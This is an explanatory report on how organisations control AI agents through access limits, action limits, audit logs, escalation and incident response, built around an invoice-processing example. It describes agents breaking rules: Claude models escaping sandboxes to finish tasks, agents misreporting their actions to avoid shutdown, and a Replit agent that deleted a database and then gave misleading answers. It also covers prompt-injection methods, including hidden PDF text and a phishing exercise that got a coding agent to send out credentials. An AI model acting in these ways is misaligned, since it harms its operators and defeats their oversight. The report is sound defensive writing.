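# Controls for AI agents in organisations: access, actions, logs, escalation and incident response

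## What is an AI agent in a company, and what counts as a control on it?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools, often without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle paperwork, and give them accounts in the systems their employees use. With these accounts, agents can read confidential files, change records, send messages and spend money. A control is any measure a company uses to limit what an agent can do with that access, find out what it did, or repair the damage when it goes wrong. Controls fall into five categories: limits on access, limits on actions, audit logs, escalation to a person, and incident response.

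The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on what an agent is, but it lists common features. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Acting is the feature that matters for controls, because it lets an agent pay an invoice that a chatbot could only summarise.

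### The parts of an agent

An AI agent in a manufacturer's accounts department might handle the invoices that suppliers email. It reads each one, checks it against the purchase order (the manufacturer's record of what it ordered and at what price) and submits the payment.

The core of an agent is a large language model, which on its own can only take in text and produce more text. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment in which it runs. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes this layer as the means by which a model receives context, proposes actions, keeps state and has effects outside itself. A tool is an interface through which the agent reads from or acts on another system. The invoice agent has tools for reading the mailbox, looking up purchase orders, looking up a supplier's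 record with its bank account, submitting payments and sending email. It may also have a memory, which holds notes from earlier runs, such as a note that one supplier always bills freight separately. Its credentials, which the model itself does not need to see, are the keys and tokens that the mail server or the payment system uses to verify that a request comes from a recognised account.

These parts work in a loop. As the AI company Anthropic describes it in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Suppose an invoice arrives for 42 chairs. The harness passes the text and the standing instructions to the model, which responds with a request to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup and returns an order for 40 chairs. The model could then search the mailbox for an explanation,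 write to the supplier, pay for 40, pay for 42 or hand the case to a clerk. Agents are useful, and need controls, because they make choices like this one that no programmer specified in advance.

### Why a valid credential does not settle what is authorised

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent handle an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the order and the supplier's record, notices odd details and decides whether to continue or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules quickly and consistently, and stops when an input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which of its tools to use and adapts when information is missing.

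Suppose an invoice carries a new bank account number. A careful clerk phones the supplier. A conventional program finds a mismatch and halts, which makes its speed tolerable. An agent works at software speed too and might also halt, but it might instead find an email announcing the change, accept that explanation, and pay.

A credential establishes that a request comes from a known account and that the account may use the system. It doesn't establish that the request is part of the job the company gave the agent, so a system can accept a payment that nobody authorised. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent tries to renew a lapsing subscription with a permitted vendor, at a permitted price, when nobody has authorised the contract. Training and the fear of dismissal mostly keep employees from using their access in ways the company hasn't authorised, and conventional software can use its access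 only in the ways its code specifies. Neither safeguard restrains an agent to the same degree.

A principal is the person, organisation or workload (a running program) whose identity and authority stand behind a request. A payment by the invoice agent has at least two principals, the agent's own account and the accounts department it acts for. An agent's permissions can differ from those of the person instructing it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the hypothetical case of an agent with broad write access for installing security patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group tells it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the permissions of the person who asked.

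The agencies recommend that companies give each agent a distinct identity and hold it strictly to least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders but not edit them, because with edit access it could change an order to match any invoice.

### Instructions inside the model, controls outside it

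The easiest way to limit an agent is to tell it what not to do. The manufacturer can write into the standing instructions that the agent must never pay into an account missing from the supplier's record. The model's developer can also train the model to pause when in doubt. Both measures help, and both act inside the model, which receives instructions and invoices as text.

This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool response as an instruction. Anthropic gives the example of an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. For the invoice agent, the injected text could be a notice, in white type on a PDF's white background, that the accounts department has approved a new bank account for the supplier.

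Developers have greatly reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports a rate of roughly 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapt to the model's responses. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 come from different set-ups and are not directly comparable. These rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly, for example by sending the manufacturer fifteen invoices. More training does not always help. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt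 injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack.

An attacker can also reach an agent through its user. In February 2026, as an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic phished an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt hid an instruction among ordinary set-up steps to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, defences that look for departures from the user's intent could not detect the attack, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped it. Agents can also get around controls without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach an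 objective, and Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, to finish a task.

An enforced control works regardless of the model's reasoning. If the payment system rejects every account missing from the supplier's record, the white type in the PDF cannot divert the payment to one, even if it fools the agent. Anthropic says prompts and training shape what an agent tends to do, while its environment determines what it can do. IMDA likewise recommends blocking calls to a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it. Its framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a cryptographic authorisation that sets, among other things, which employee records the agent can access and the maximum total bank transfer. Every action then passes through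 secure hardware, which blocks anything outside those terms.

Controls outside the agent's model can also fail, as the sandbox escapes show. Anthropic found that a network filter it had built let data out, while the older, widely used isolation software held. A rule also covers only what someone has written down, and no simple rule can detect an invoice for consulting hours that nobody worked. For risks that are hard to put into rules, IMDA accepts safeguards that rely on a model, and the manufacturer might well have a second model review the payments that the agent proposes. The second model is separate from the agent's, but it also makes mistakes. OpenAI therefore treats such checks as advisory and holds that they should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically.

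### How much an agent could do

OpenAI offers three terms for assessing a deployment, and the invoice agent shows why one would not be enough. Suppose the payment system pays only accounts in the supplier records, which the agent cannot edit. An employee must approve any payment above $10,000 before the system makes it. If a payment would take the agent's total since the last review above $50,000, the system also holds it until an employee has reviewed the payments made so far.

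The reachable surface is everything the agent can access, every action it can take and every destination it can reach. For the invoice agent, that means the whole mailbox, all purchase orders, every supplier's bank details, the payment system and, if nothing restricts the email tool, any email address.

The effective blast radius is the harm an agent can still do with all enforced controls in place. The invoice agent cannot pay a stranger, but it can still pay a real supplier for goods that never arrived, pay the same invoice twice, or email one supplier's prices to a competitor.

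The maximum completed effect is the worst result the agent can cause by itself before a person or system independent of it has to decide. In money, that is $50,000 in wrong payments, because the approval threshold is $10,000 per payment and five payments of that size can go out before anyone looks.

A control can reduce one of these while barely affecting the others. If an employee has to approve each outgoing email, the agent can no longer disclose data by email on its own. But it has still read the bank details, and OpenAI points out that data may leave by another permitted path. The invoice agent, for example, could put the details in the free-text reference on a bank transfer. Companies can record what each agent can do on its own in a capability profile and compare that profile with the controls they have.

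### The five categories

- Access restriction limits which systems, data, credentials and network destinations an agent can reach. The invoice agent gets the billing mailbox and no other.
- Action limitation limits which operations an agent can complete in the systems it reaches, and at what size, rate and in what combination. The rule often sits in a policy gateway, a component outside the model that checks each proposed tool call and allows, blocks or escalates it.
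- An audit log is a protected record of what an agent did, under whose authority and with what result.
- Human escalation is a pause in which a decision passes from the agent to a person before the action takes effect.
- Incident response means stopping an agent, containing and repairing what it did, and correcting the cause.

Audit logs and incident response count as controls even though neither prevents a bad payment, because they affect how long the error goes unnoticed and how much of the money the company recovers. They count only while the agent cannot tamper with them, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in environments with no write access to the logs.

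### Who operates which control

A company can run an agent on its own infrastructure and buy only the model's responses from a provider, or it can use an agent whose platform and harness the provider operates. OpenAI calls the first arrangement enterprise-managed and the second platform-managed. The table shows how the company and the provider divide the work for the invoice agent.

| Control | The company runs the agent | A provider runs the agent |
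|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | The company issues credentials and sets file and network limits | The provider keeps customers apart and protects the credentials it stores; the company chooses the users, data and applications to connect |
| Action limitation | The company enforces limits in its gateway and its payment system | The provider supplies settings for read and write actions; the company configures them and keeps the limits in its payment system |
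| Audit log | The company records the agent's runs, tool calls and effects | The provider records runs and tool calls; the company collects these and matches them with its payment records |
| Human escalation | The company builds the approval step and staffs it | The provider supplies the approval step; the company decides which actions need it and who answers |
| Incident response | The company stops the agent, revokes its access and repairs the records | The provider deals with faults in its platform; the company disconnects the agent, revokes access in its own systems and repairs the records |

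Mixed arrangements are common enough that OpenAI warns that a company remains responsible for a connector it manages, even when an agent on a provider's servers sends the request.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) describes a real example of the provider-run case, agents that customers build inside ChatGPT. The customer's administrators decide who may build and publish agents and which applications they can use. Actions that write to other systems need human approval by default, but the employee who builds an agent can configure that behaviour. The platform exports logs for audit. OpenAI tells administrators to define their own expectations for rollback and incident response before a broad rollout. In the chat application Slack, the platform cannot pause a run to authenticate each person, so the agent generally works through a shared connection or one that its builder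 configured. The authority behind a request may then belong to someone other than the person who typed it, which affects who counts as the agent's principal.

Final accountability for an AI agent stays with one party even when several share the work. Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) assigns exactly one responsible party to each component of an AI system. For an agent that negotiates supplier contracts, the platform provider is responsible for the engine that coordinates its steps, the application developer for the guardrails, and the company that deploys it for the business rules and for when a person must step in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner", who is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and cannot delegate that accountability. Similarly, Air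 Canada had to honour a discount in 2024 that its customer service chatbot had wrongly described to a passenger, although the airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity.

IMDA advises companies that buy an agent from a provider to ask for features such as narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the provider doesn't offer these, IMDA suggests considering another product or not giving the agent access to sensitive data.

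## Which risk does each kind of control address, and can one replace another?

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies sorted the risks of AI agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Most of these risks call for more than one of the five categories of control, and most controls help with several risks. One control can sometimes replace another against a particular harm, but removing any of the five from the invoice agent allows a failure that the other four do not fully address.

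### Five groups of risk

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when someone else gets to use the agent's access. An attacker may steal the agent's keys, or an ordinary user may use a powerful agent's permissions, as with the deleted firewall logs. Security engineers call the second case the confused deputy problem.

Design and configuration risks come from how people set up a system. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker later compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent keeps using the old authorisation. Because little separates this agent from the billing and refund agents, the attacker reaches those too.

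Behaviour risks concern what the agent chooses to do. It may misread an instruction, obey an injected one, or reach its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates because they force restarts. The agencies also count deception as a behaviour risk, such as when an agent misreports its actions to avoid a shutdown.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One agent's invented answer can become another agent's input. A small fault in how agents hand over tasks can set off so many repeated calls that the system runs out of capacity.

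Accountability risks arise when an action can't be traced to its cause or to someone who answers for it. If three agents each do part of a payment approval and each keeps its own partial log, an investigator may be unable to tell which agent made a mistake.

The groups overlap. Third-party components appear under both design and structure, for example, and impersonation appears under both privilege and structure.

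### Matching the risks to the controls

The agencies arrange their recommendations by stage of an agent's life, from design to operation, rather than by risk group. The table matches each risk group to the five categories of control.

| Risk group | Example for the invoice agent | Most direct control | Other controls it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent can edit supplier records that it only needs to read | Access restriction | Action limits reduce what the extra access is worth; incident response takes it away |
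| Design and configuration | The payment system checks the agent's permissions at start-up and never again | None | Any of the five, because the mistake can sit in any of them |
| Behaviour | The agent believes a forged email about a new bank account | Action limitation | Escalation for cases that no rule can settle; access restriction, so that a misled agent can read less |
| Structure | A purchasing agent passes on a wrong quantity and the invoice agent pays for it | None; access restriction and action limitation share the work | Logs that follow a task from one agent to the next; incident response that can stop several agents together |
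| Accountability | Nobody can tell who authorised a payment | Audit log | Access restriction, to give each agent its own identity |

Accountability risk comes closest to matching a single control, the log. But if the invoice agent shares an account with the clerks, even a complete log of that account's payments does not show who made them. Design and configuration risk has no single matching control, because the fault may be an outdated list of suppliers, a threshold with an extra zero or a log that nobody switched on.

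*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, gives two reasons why controls overlap: they target similar failures, or they limit how far the same damage can spread. It also warns of significant residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has applied its controls.

### Removing one control at a time

Suppose the manufacturer has all five controls. It limits the agent's access and payments as described earlier, and an employee approves each payment above $10,000 and reviews the total at every $50,000. It also keeps a protected log and has a named team that can stop the agent.

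Without access restrictions, the agent can read every mailbox in the company and connect to any address on the internet. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then make it collect salary data. The payment limits would not stop this, because no money moves. Requiring approval for outgoing email would not stop the agent from reading the data or sending it out by another route. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes how an attacker can get an agent to put sensitive data into the address of a web page and then visit the page. The manufacturer could block that route too, but it would have to anticipate all the others. The log would help the manufacturer work out what had leaked, and revoking the agent's access would prevent more leaks, but neither would get the salary data back.

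Without action limitation, access to the payment system is all or nothing. An agent with access can pay the same invoice twice, or pay forty invoices from a dishonest but registered supplier within a minute. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that access control can rule out categories of action but not sequences of them. The invoice agent has to read one supplier's prices and email another supplier, and no access rule can allow both while preventing it from putting the prices in the email. The $10,000 approval would disappear too, because holding a payment until someone has looked at it requires a rule in the payment system.

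Suppose an agent with no audit log pays for goods that never arrived, and the company notices months later at a stocktake. The bank statement shows the payment, but not whether the agent relied on a forged delivery note or which other payments rest on the same note. Asking the agent is a poor substitute for a log. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, cites a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Nor can a log replace the limits, because even a perfect log does not prevent payments.

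Without human escalation, a rule can only allow or block an action. The policy engine that Díaz and colleagues describe can also ask the user to confirm it. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and ask for confirmation of one between $100 and $500. The manufacturer needs this third option when it can't tell whether a $30,000 consulting invoice from a registered supplier is genuine. Blocking all such invoices would stop legitimate work, and paying them all would let a fraudster take $30,000 at a time.

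A company might instead have a person approve everything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* raises several objections. A fleet of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. A violation may already have happened before the agent asks for approval, and an attacker can lead an agent to that point through steps that each look innocent. The approver may also depend on what the agent tells them. In an example from Sotiropoulos, an AI assistant tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified". A poisoned entry in the assistant's memory had influenced the verification, and the employee approves the payment, which is fraudulent.

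Without incident response, someone might see in the log at 10 a.m. that the agent has been paying duplicate invoices since 8 a.m., but have no authority or means to stop it. The $50,000 hold would eventually halt the payments, but it would not recover the money, correct the accounts or fix whatever made the agent pay twice.

### When one control can stand in for another

Experiments that remove controls from agents give more mixed results than this exercise. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to find eligible recipients in a set of records and send only to them. It had three controls: a stated purpose, a permission check on its searches and a final check at the point of sending. Any one of them was enough to prevent wrong sends. The paper calls this redundancy, which is useful because one control can fail without causing a wrong send.

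The result depends on which harm one counts, though. With the permission check removed, the agent retrieved records beyond its scope in 11 of 15 runs but did not act on them. The stated purpose had therefore replaced the permission check as protection against a wrong send, but not against reading the wrong records. With only the final check in place, the agent kept trying and failing, and took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 with all three controls. In two of those runs it reached no recipients.

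A stated purpose is an instruction inside the model, and a company cannot rely on such an instruction to work. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026) reports 50 trials of an agent that had to reach agreements within a policy. The table shows how often the agent broke the policy and how often it reached an agreement that complied.

| Control | Trials with a violation | Trials with a valid agreement |
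|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 6% |
| Policy written in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Enforced minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| Monitor that blocks violations | 0% | 62% |
| Full system, which blocks and then replans | 0% | 94% |

The written policy had no effect in this test, and enforcing a single rule still left many violations because the rule covered only the price. Blocking every violation was safe, but over a third of the trials then ended without a valid agreement. When the system could replan a blocked action, most of those trials reached one. The task differed from the one in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, so the two results don't show how often instructions work in general.

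Even two controls in the same category may not be interchangeable. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) removed layers of protection one by one and found that checking an agent's credential and checking its attestation each stopped failures that the other missed. An attestation is evidence that the agent runs the expected software. The test used synthetic data and replayed benchmark cases, not live agents.

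Together, the experiments suggest that one control can replace another when both block the same route to the same harm. Before dropping a control as redundant, the manufacturer should list the harms it prevents and check, for each one, whether another control blocks the same route.

### Before, during and after the action

The controls also work at different times. Access restriction sets what an agent can reach before the agent tries to do anything. Action limitation and escalation apply after the agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. The system writes the log while the agent works, but people mostly use it afterwards. Incident response starts once someone has noticed a problem.

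The later controls matter because the earlier ones let some harmful actions through. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* reports a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, of rules that tie each action to a permitted destination and to the user's intent. The rules left 93.8% of users' legitimate tasks intact and blocked 88.9% of the injected goals that would have had side effects, but about one in nine of those goals still got through.

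Several controls work only if another is already there:

- Escalation needs an action that something can hold. If the payment system executes every request on receipt, the employee has nothing left to approve. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators should decide when approval is necessary, and should not leave that decision to the agent.
- An audit log needs separate identities, which are part of access restriction.
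- Incident response needs a log, to show what to repair, and a way to revoke access. OpenAI notes that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Repair also takes preparation. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed set of controls for companies that run agents, puts rollback at the gateway in front of each system, using transactions that the company can reverse or actions that compensate for the original. The manufacturer, for example, could hold payments in a batch until the evening so that a clerk can still cancel one in the afternoon.

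Controls can also be sorted by these dependencies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates foundational controls, which are identity, logging and shared records, from prevention and recovery controls. The foundational controls come first because attribution and recovery depend on them. By that reasoning, the manufacturer should give the agent its own account and turn on the log before letting it pay anyone.

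### Other ways to divide the field

Díaz and colleagues propose three principles for developers of agents: an agent must have well-defined human controllers, its powers must be limited, and people must be able to observe its actions and planning. The second principle covers both access restriction and action limitation. These two controls could be treated as one, since a credential that lets the invoice agent read purchase orders but not edit them restricts both access and actions. But an agent with exactly the right access can still pay an invoice twice, which is a reason to keep them separate.

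The first principle requires a person to confirm critical or irreversible actions, which is a form of escalation, but it also requires the system to distinguish its controllers' instructions from text that the agent only reads. None of the three principles covers repair, although Díaz and colleagues say that incident response depends on observability. Leaving out repair makes more sense for an agent's developer than for a company that has to recover its money.

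OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, takes the opposite approach and lists threats. It drew up its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links six of the ten entries to a named attack or incident.

The OWASP entries are narrower than the agencies' groups. Goal hijack, for example, is only one of the agencies' behaviour risks, and rogue agents are one of their structural risks. The finer division is useful to engineers because the remedies differ. Validating what goes into an agent's memory protects against poisoning, but not against an agent that misuses a legitimate tool. The OWASP list also has an entry for attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent, as in the case of the finance employee, which the agencies do not group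 separately. The agencies treat accountability as a risk, while none of the ten OWASP entries is about failing to trace an action.

A company can use a list of threats to decide what to test for and a list of controls to decide what to build and who should run it. The manufacturer could write its test cases from the OWASP entries and use the five categories of controls to assign the work.

### What the five categories leave out

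The five categories cover how a company limits, records or repairs an agent's actions, but not whether it should use an agent in the first place. The agencies suggest that a company first consider dropping a low-value process, which may carry less risk than automating it.

They also leave out model training, which makes prompt injection harder but, as Díaz and colleagues also conclude, cannot rule it out.

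Supply-chain review means checking tools and components that come from other companies. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend allowing only approved tools in approved versions. The version matters because, as OpenAI warns, an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write. If the supplier of the purchase order tool added an editing function, the invoice agent might gain the edit access that the manufacturer had meant to withhold. OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until their owner has reviewed them.

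The most important omission for design and configuration risks is testing before release. The agencies recommend trying an agent in a sandbox and having a red team, a group that plays the attacker, look for loopholes. They also caution that existing tests only partly capture real conditions and that an agent may behave differently during an evaluation, so good test results do not justify removing a payment limit. But a test can show whether the limit works. For example, the manufacturer can have the agent submit a dummy payment of $10,001 and see whether the system holds it.

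## How is an agent's access restricted?

A company restricts an agent's access by controlling which credentials the agent can obtain and by limiting what the computer that runs it can read and connect to. It needs both because checking a credential protects only the system that does the checking. Once the invoice agent has read a supplier's bank details, for example, the supplier database cannot control where the agent sends them.

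### One request, step by step

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 40 chairs at $3,200, and the agent needs the matching purchase order. OpenAI describes a sequence of identities and temporary credentials for such a request, which could work as follows for the invoice agent.

1. **The agent's identity.** The program that runs the agent has a cryptographic key of its own, separate from any employee's login, and uses it to prove which program it is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a registry of agents and refusing any key that is not in it.
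2. **The user.** A clerk signs in and tells the agent to process the morning's invoices. An invoice that arrives at 3 a.m. has no clerk behind it, so there the request starts with a scheduling system, under a standing instruction from the accounts department.
3. **The task token.** The company's identity system issues a signed digital record that ties the running agent to the clerk and sets out the purpose and scope of the task.
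4. **The exchange.** The harness presents the task token to a credential broker, a service that stores keys and issues temporary ones. The broker compares the request with the task's scope and returns a credential for reading one purchase order. Had the agent asked for payroll data, the broker would have refused, and no payroll credential would exist for anyone to misuse.
5. **The check at the resource.** The purchase-order system verifies that the credential is genuine, current and meant for this system. It then checks who is acting, for whom, and whether the task covers this order.
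6. **Expiry.** A few minutes later the credential stops working, even if the harness has crashed in the meantime. The task token expires when the task ends.

To pay the invoice, the agent needs another exchange and another credential. The manufacturer might choose these settings:

| | Task token | Purchase-order credential | Payment credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by | The credential broker | The purchase-order system | The payment system |
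| Allows | Requesting credentials for the morning's invoices | Reading one order | Submitting one payment |
| Lasts | Until the batch is done, at most two hours | Five minutes | Two minutes |

The harness handles all of these outside the model's context window, the text that the model processes. The model never has a key, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot make it reveal one. Someone who stole the purchase-order credential from the harness could read one order for five minutes. If the system also requires proof of the agent's own key, the thief would need that key too.

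None of these steps verifies that the invoice is genuine. A forged invoice that matches a real order would get a valid credential at every step, so the payment system needs its own limits.

### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

Giving the agent its own login takes more work than letting it use the clerks' existing one, but the log then shows which actions were the agent's. The manufacturer can also give the agent fewer permissions in the payment system than the clerks have, and can stop the agent without changing a shared password and locking the clerks out.

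Long-lived API keys cause a different problem. An API key is a fixed string that many systems accept from whoever presents it. If the key is valid for a year, so is every copy, including one forgotten in a configuration file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share among several agents or protect poorly. The theft may go unnoticed for some time because detection tools look for unusual behaviour, and a thief who submits payments with the invoice agent's key looks like the agent doing its normal work.

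The agencies advise replacing such keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. But some older accounting systems accept only a fixed key. With these systems, the manufacturer can store the key in the broker and have the broker make the call, so that neither the model nor the harness holds it. The key would still be useful to a thief, but the manufacturer has only one copy to protect.

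### Delegation and the confused deputy

Delegation means that one principal lets another act with some of its authority. For example, a clerk delegates to an invoice agent, which may delegate part of the work to another agent. Each delegation can lead to the confused deputy problem, in which someone uses an agent's authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risk of broad access with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation puts the agent in charge of purchasing approvals and messages to vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody considered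 dangerous, and uses it to send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that are beyond an ordinary user's permissions. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change.

The financial systems confirmed that the procurement agent had permission but didn't check whose request it was carrying out, so the attacker didn't need to break into them.

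One remedy is to require permission for both the agent and the person making the request. Suppose a warehouse worker, who has no access to suppliers' bank details, asks the invoice agent for them. The agent can read the details, so the database will release them unless it also checks the worker's permission. This remedy also works for one of the agencies' examples of excessive access, a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking.

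An agent processing an invoice may follow instructions hidden in it and request another supplier's details. Checking the permissions of the clerk it works for does not block the request, because the clerk is allowed to see every supplier's details. Only limiting the agent's access to what the task needs can block it. If the agent's credential covers just the supplier whose invoice it is processing, it cannot retrieve any other supplier's record.

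Authority should also shrink each time one agent delegates to another. If the invoice agent asks a second agent to read a delivery note, the second agent should get access to that note only. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and would let them delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom.

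### Why start-up is too early to decide

An agent's permissions can change while it runs. Suppose the invoice agent starts at 8 a.m., and at 10 a.m. the manufacturer suspends a supplier over suspected fraud. If the payment system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, the agent can keep paying that supplier for the rest of the day. In the agencies' customer support scenario, an attacker exploited this sort of outdated approval.

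The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central service that decides on each request when the agent makes it. The agent should also prove its identity again before a privileged action. Checking each request centrally makes it slightly slower, and a failure of the central service can stop the agent altogether. For payments, stopping is better than letting the agent continue unchecked, because a supplier can usually wait an hour for its money.

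These checks are still needed when credentials are short-lived. A five-minute credential issued at 9:58 reflects the information the broker had then. Unless the payment system checks again, the suspended supplier could receive a payment at 10:02. The manufacturer might accept that gap for reading orders but require a fresh decision for each payment.

### The state of standards

Most parts of this sequence are older than AI agents. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for authorisation, lets an application act for a user without receiving the user's password. A 2020 extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, defines how a program swaps one token for another. The new token can identify both the user and the party acting for them. There is still no settled way to apply these standards to software that chooses its own next step and may hand work to other agents.

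*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposed extending OAuth with separate tokens for the user's identity, the agent's identity and the delegation that links them. A service that receives these tokens can verify who authorised the agent and what they authorised it to do. The paper also proposed turning permissions written in ordinary language into formal access rules that others can audit.

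In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper outlines a possible project and invites comments, but sets no requirements. By August, when OpenAI surveyed the field, NIST also had an AI Agent Standards Initiative and had summarised public responses on agent security.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was no further along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft by Kasselman and colleagues that OpenAI cites, mainly describes how to use existing standards for agents. In August it was still an individual draft, meaning that its authors had submitted it but the IETF had not adopted it. In May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners had listed immature standards among the risks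 of agents.

This gap is tolerable inside one company, where the manufacturer runs its own broker and can decide what its tokens contain. It matters more when a supplier's agent contacts the manufacturer's agent, because the two companies then need a shared way to verify whom each agent represents and what it may agree to.

### Limits on files, programs and network traffic

An agent can often open files on its own computer, start other programs and connect to the internet without presenting a credential, so limiting its credentials does not restrict everything it can reach. The harness may restrict some of this, but OpenAI warns that having a harness does not in itself isolate an agent. Isolation has to come from the environment where the agent runs, such as a locked-down server or a container (which separates a program from others on the same machine).

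File-system limits determine which files the agent can open or change. The invoice agent needs a working folder for the current invoice, but it has no reason to open an administrator's home folder, which may contain keys.

Process limits determine which programs the agent can start and what those programs can do. Opening attachments is a particular danger for the invoice agent, because a malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the PDF reader and run the attacker's code. If the PDF reader runs in its own container with no keys and no network connection, there is little for that code to steal and it cannot send anything out.

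Network limits determine which systems the agent can connect to. The manufacturer can block all outgoing traffic except traffic to the mail server, the broker, the model provider and the company systems the agent uses. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend placing high-risk agents in separate parts of the network, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot easily move to another.

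### How data leaves despite correct permissions

If the invoice agent requests a supplier's bank details to check an invoice, the database correctly releases the record because the credential is valid and the task covers that supplier. The details are then in the model's context window. If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send them to an outside website, the database's permissions cannot prevent the transfer, because the database is not involved in it. A network limit can block the transfer if the website is not on the list of permitted destinations.

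OpenAI says that a policy allowing an agent to read customer records for analysis is incomplete unless something also limits where the data can go. It advises companies to review tools in combination as well as individually. For example, a tool for running commands can bypass higher-level controls if the agent also has unrestricted network access.

An agent limited to a list of permitted destinations can still send data to outsiders. The invoice agent needs access to the mail server, which lets it email anyone. If the list includes a file-sharing service, an attacker may have an account there too. The manufacturer therefore has to restrict recipients and accounts as well as servers. It also shares data with the model provider by design, because the provider processes whatever text the harness passes to the model.

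Splitting the work between agents can close some of these routes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. The manufacturer could have one agent read the invoices and produce only a supplier number, an order number and an amount. A second agent would look up the bank details and submit the payment without seeing the original text. Text hidden in a PDF could still make the first agent report a wrong amount, but it would not reach the second agent.

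### The Binance theft

One of Binance's own AI tools helped thieves take about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange in October 2026. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes at length from Binance's account of the attack.

In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who did what on the team. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and got him to download a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer.

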